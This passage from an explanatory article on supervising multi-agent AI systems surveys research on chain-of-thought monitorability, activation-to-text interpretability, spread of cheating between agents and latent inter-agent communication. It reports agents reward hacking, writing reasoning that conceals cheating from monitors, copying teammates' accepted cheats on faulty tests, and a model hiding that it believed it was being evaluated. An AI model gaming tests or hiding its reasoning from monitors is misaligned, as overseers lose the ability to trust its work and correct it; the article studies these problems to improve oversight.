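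"Safety" is also defined broadly here. The largest drop, from 83.5% to 64.2%, was on TruthfulQA, where an unsafe answer is typically a popular misconception, while scores for refusing the right requests improved. Opus and DeepSeek each lost about 15 points overall in map-reduce, while Llama and Gemini 3 Pro gained slightly.

Still, a deployed pipeline could lose an important instruction between steps, just as this one lost the answer options. The loss would be hard to detect from the final answers, since 91.9% of the map-reduce errors were confidently wrong. Readable messages did help Gringras, who traced the missing options by logging what each worker received.

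### Monitoring the reasoning of trained agents

The supervisor of a trained agent loop depends more on what the model writes. Researchers often measure the monitorability of this reasoning, meaning how well another model can detect misbehaviour by reading it. Monitorability is a less demanding standard than faithfulness, because reasoning can leave a lot out and still reveal cheating.

Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that a monitor could detect reward hacking in coding tasks by reading an agent's reasoning. They then trained agents to satisfy the monitor as well. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it, according to Vaid's summary in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which penalising only the agent's final actions led to concealment too.

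Later experiments show that a model's reasoning can become less informative even when training doesn't directly reward or penalize the reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports sharp drops in monitor accuracy in two training environments where the reward depended only on the task. Rewarding the model for satisfying a monitor made the problem worse in all three environments. Adding mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, to the reward kept the reasoning monitorable and prevented reward hacking.

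Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, isolated the effect of a flawed reward. From each of three open-weight models, they trained one version on a correct reward and another on a flawed one. The flawed rewards favoured the following behaviour:

- writing more words than the prompt allowed;
- preferring a Gemini model's answer to a Claude model's when people had rated the two equally;
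- writing code that passed at least one test and failed at least one.

By the end of training, the models with flawed rewards hacked them in 87% of runs on average, while the control models produced the same kinds of output in 5%. A monitor that read the task and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacking runs. In their reasoning, the models mostly discussed the task as written. Some, for instance, reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote three times as much.

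These rewards contradicted the instructions, whereas a real training set is more likely to have flaws in only some of its tasks. The monitor also didn't see the outputs, where a word count would have exposed the excess length. The result shows that training on outcomes alone can make reasoning a poor guide to behaviour, but for these reasons the 18% isn't an estimate of how often a supervisor would catch a commercial agent.

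Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy. They gave a language model some training runs with different rewards and asked it to infer what the reward favoured. They then put this description into the prompt during training. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 points, depending on the measure, and models began to write things like "We need to produce buggy solution". The method doesn't require developers to know about the flaw in advance.

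Outcome training may not always make reasoning less informative. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites a paper by Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju on how training with automatically checked answers can produce monitorability as a "free gift". Developers can also train for monitorability directly, using an objective such as the one in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026).

The trend in the newest frontier models is nevertheless worrying. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This fits Christiano's 2023 expectation that written reasoning would become less faithful once models could manage without it.

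A model that leaves reasoning unwritten can still do so within each stage of a pipeline. But a pipeline makes each stage's output easier to check, and shorter stages leave less room for unwritten reasoning.

### Translating internal activity into text

Developers can also look for evidence inside the model. As a model runs, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent what it is processing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to turn these numbers into text. They start with two copies of the model. One learns to describe an activation $h$ in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for making

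$$\mathrm{Reconstruct}(\mathrm{Describe}(h)) \approx h.$$

The second copy can reconstruct the activation accurately only if the description preserves the activation's information. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, which a supervisor reading only the model's reasoning would have missed.

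However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. In principle, a misleading description could still help the second copy reconstruct the activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses monitors in production that are based on tools for translating activations into text, but says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the primary defence.

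The method works on the model, so developers could use it whether the model runs in a pipeline or a loop. If such tools become reliable, developers will have less need for a readable scaffold as evidence of a model's thinking. Outsiders can't use them on a closed model because they can't access its activations, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions for popular open models.

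### How cheating spreads between agents

Even if every agent in a team is easy to read, the team may behave differently from its members. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Agents could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The file was readable, and some agents wrote in their reasoning that past records made the approach seem acceptable.

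Rejecting the cheats helped less than one might expect. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Agents may have taken an accepted cheat as permission, or even a rejected cheat may have shown them how to pass the test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Nothing in these networks was labelled "accepted". One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

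The effect depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments show that testing agents one at a time can miss a serious problem. They don't measure how often cheating spreads in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

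Readable messages can also help contain cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after an honest teammate posted a warning, and 2 cheated after a second warning. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% still cheated in that case.

Separate contexts also reduced cheating. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that hadn't seen a cheat. A pipeline's designer can choose how much of the others' work each agent sees, and this result suggests that sharing less may sometimes be safer.

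### What it costs to communicate in text

Agents can communicate without words. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) points out that when agents use text, one has to turn its internal computation into words and the next has to turn those words back into computation. A short message may also leave out uncertainty and alternative explanations.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called LatentMAS that avoids this. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in a fixed order, as in an ordinary pipeline. The first three don't write anything. At each step, the model feeds its last internal state back in as its next input, after a small adjustment:

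$$e = hW_a,$$

where $h$ is the internal state, $W_a$ is a fixed matrix that converts it into the form the model expects as input, and $e$ is the result. After up to 80 such steps, the agent passes on its key-value cache, the stored record of everything it has processed. Only the solver writes text. This pipeline has readable control flow but no readable messages between its agents.

Zou and colleagues compared LatentMAS with teams that used the same models and roles but communicated in text. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the tests covered mathematics, science, common sense and programming.

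| Arrangement of the agents | Average gain in accuracy | Reduction in tokens | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 2.8% | 70.8% | 4 times as fast |
| Several specialists and a summariser | 4.6% | 83.7% | 4.3 times as fast |

The gain in accuracy is small, and on some tests LatentMAS did slightly worse than the text-based team. The gain in speed is much larger. If running four times as fast also cut the cost to a quarter, that would equal $\log 4/\log 10 \approx 0.6$ years of progress, or about seven months, at the tenfold yearly fall in prices that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

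The internal messages may also contribute less to accuracy than the table suggests. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) replaced each question's cache with one from a different question. On the standard benchmarks tested with Qwen3 models, this changed accuracy by less than 2.8 points. On a set of medical questions, blanking out the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while using the wrong question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiving agent evidently benefited from a normal-looking cache but hardly needed the information in it.

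The channel can carry information when the receiver needs it. In another test, only the sender saw a list matching invented names with invented words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. One model answered every question correctly with the right cache, but scored between 23% and 25% with a cache that lacked the relevant facts, about what guessing among four options would give. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) similarly swaps in messages from other examples to separate the effect of a message's content from that of its form.

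Someone supervising such a team loses the written record of what one agent told another. In the Shins example, the supervisor could no longer check the two dates, and Gringras could not have found the missing answer options by reading the workers' inputs. LatentMAS has a "debug mode" that converts internal states into text, but a supervisor would have to trust the conversion. The agents also need compatible models, or an extra component trained to translate between them. Agents built on closed models that are accessed through a text interface can't exchange caches, so for now they have to communicate in a form that people can read.
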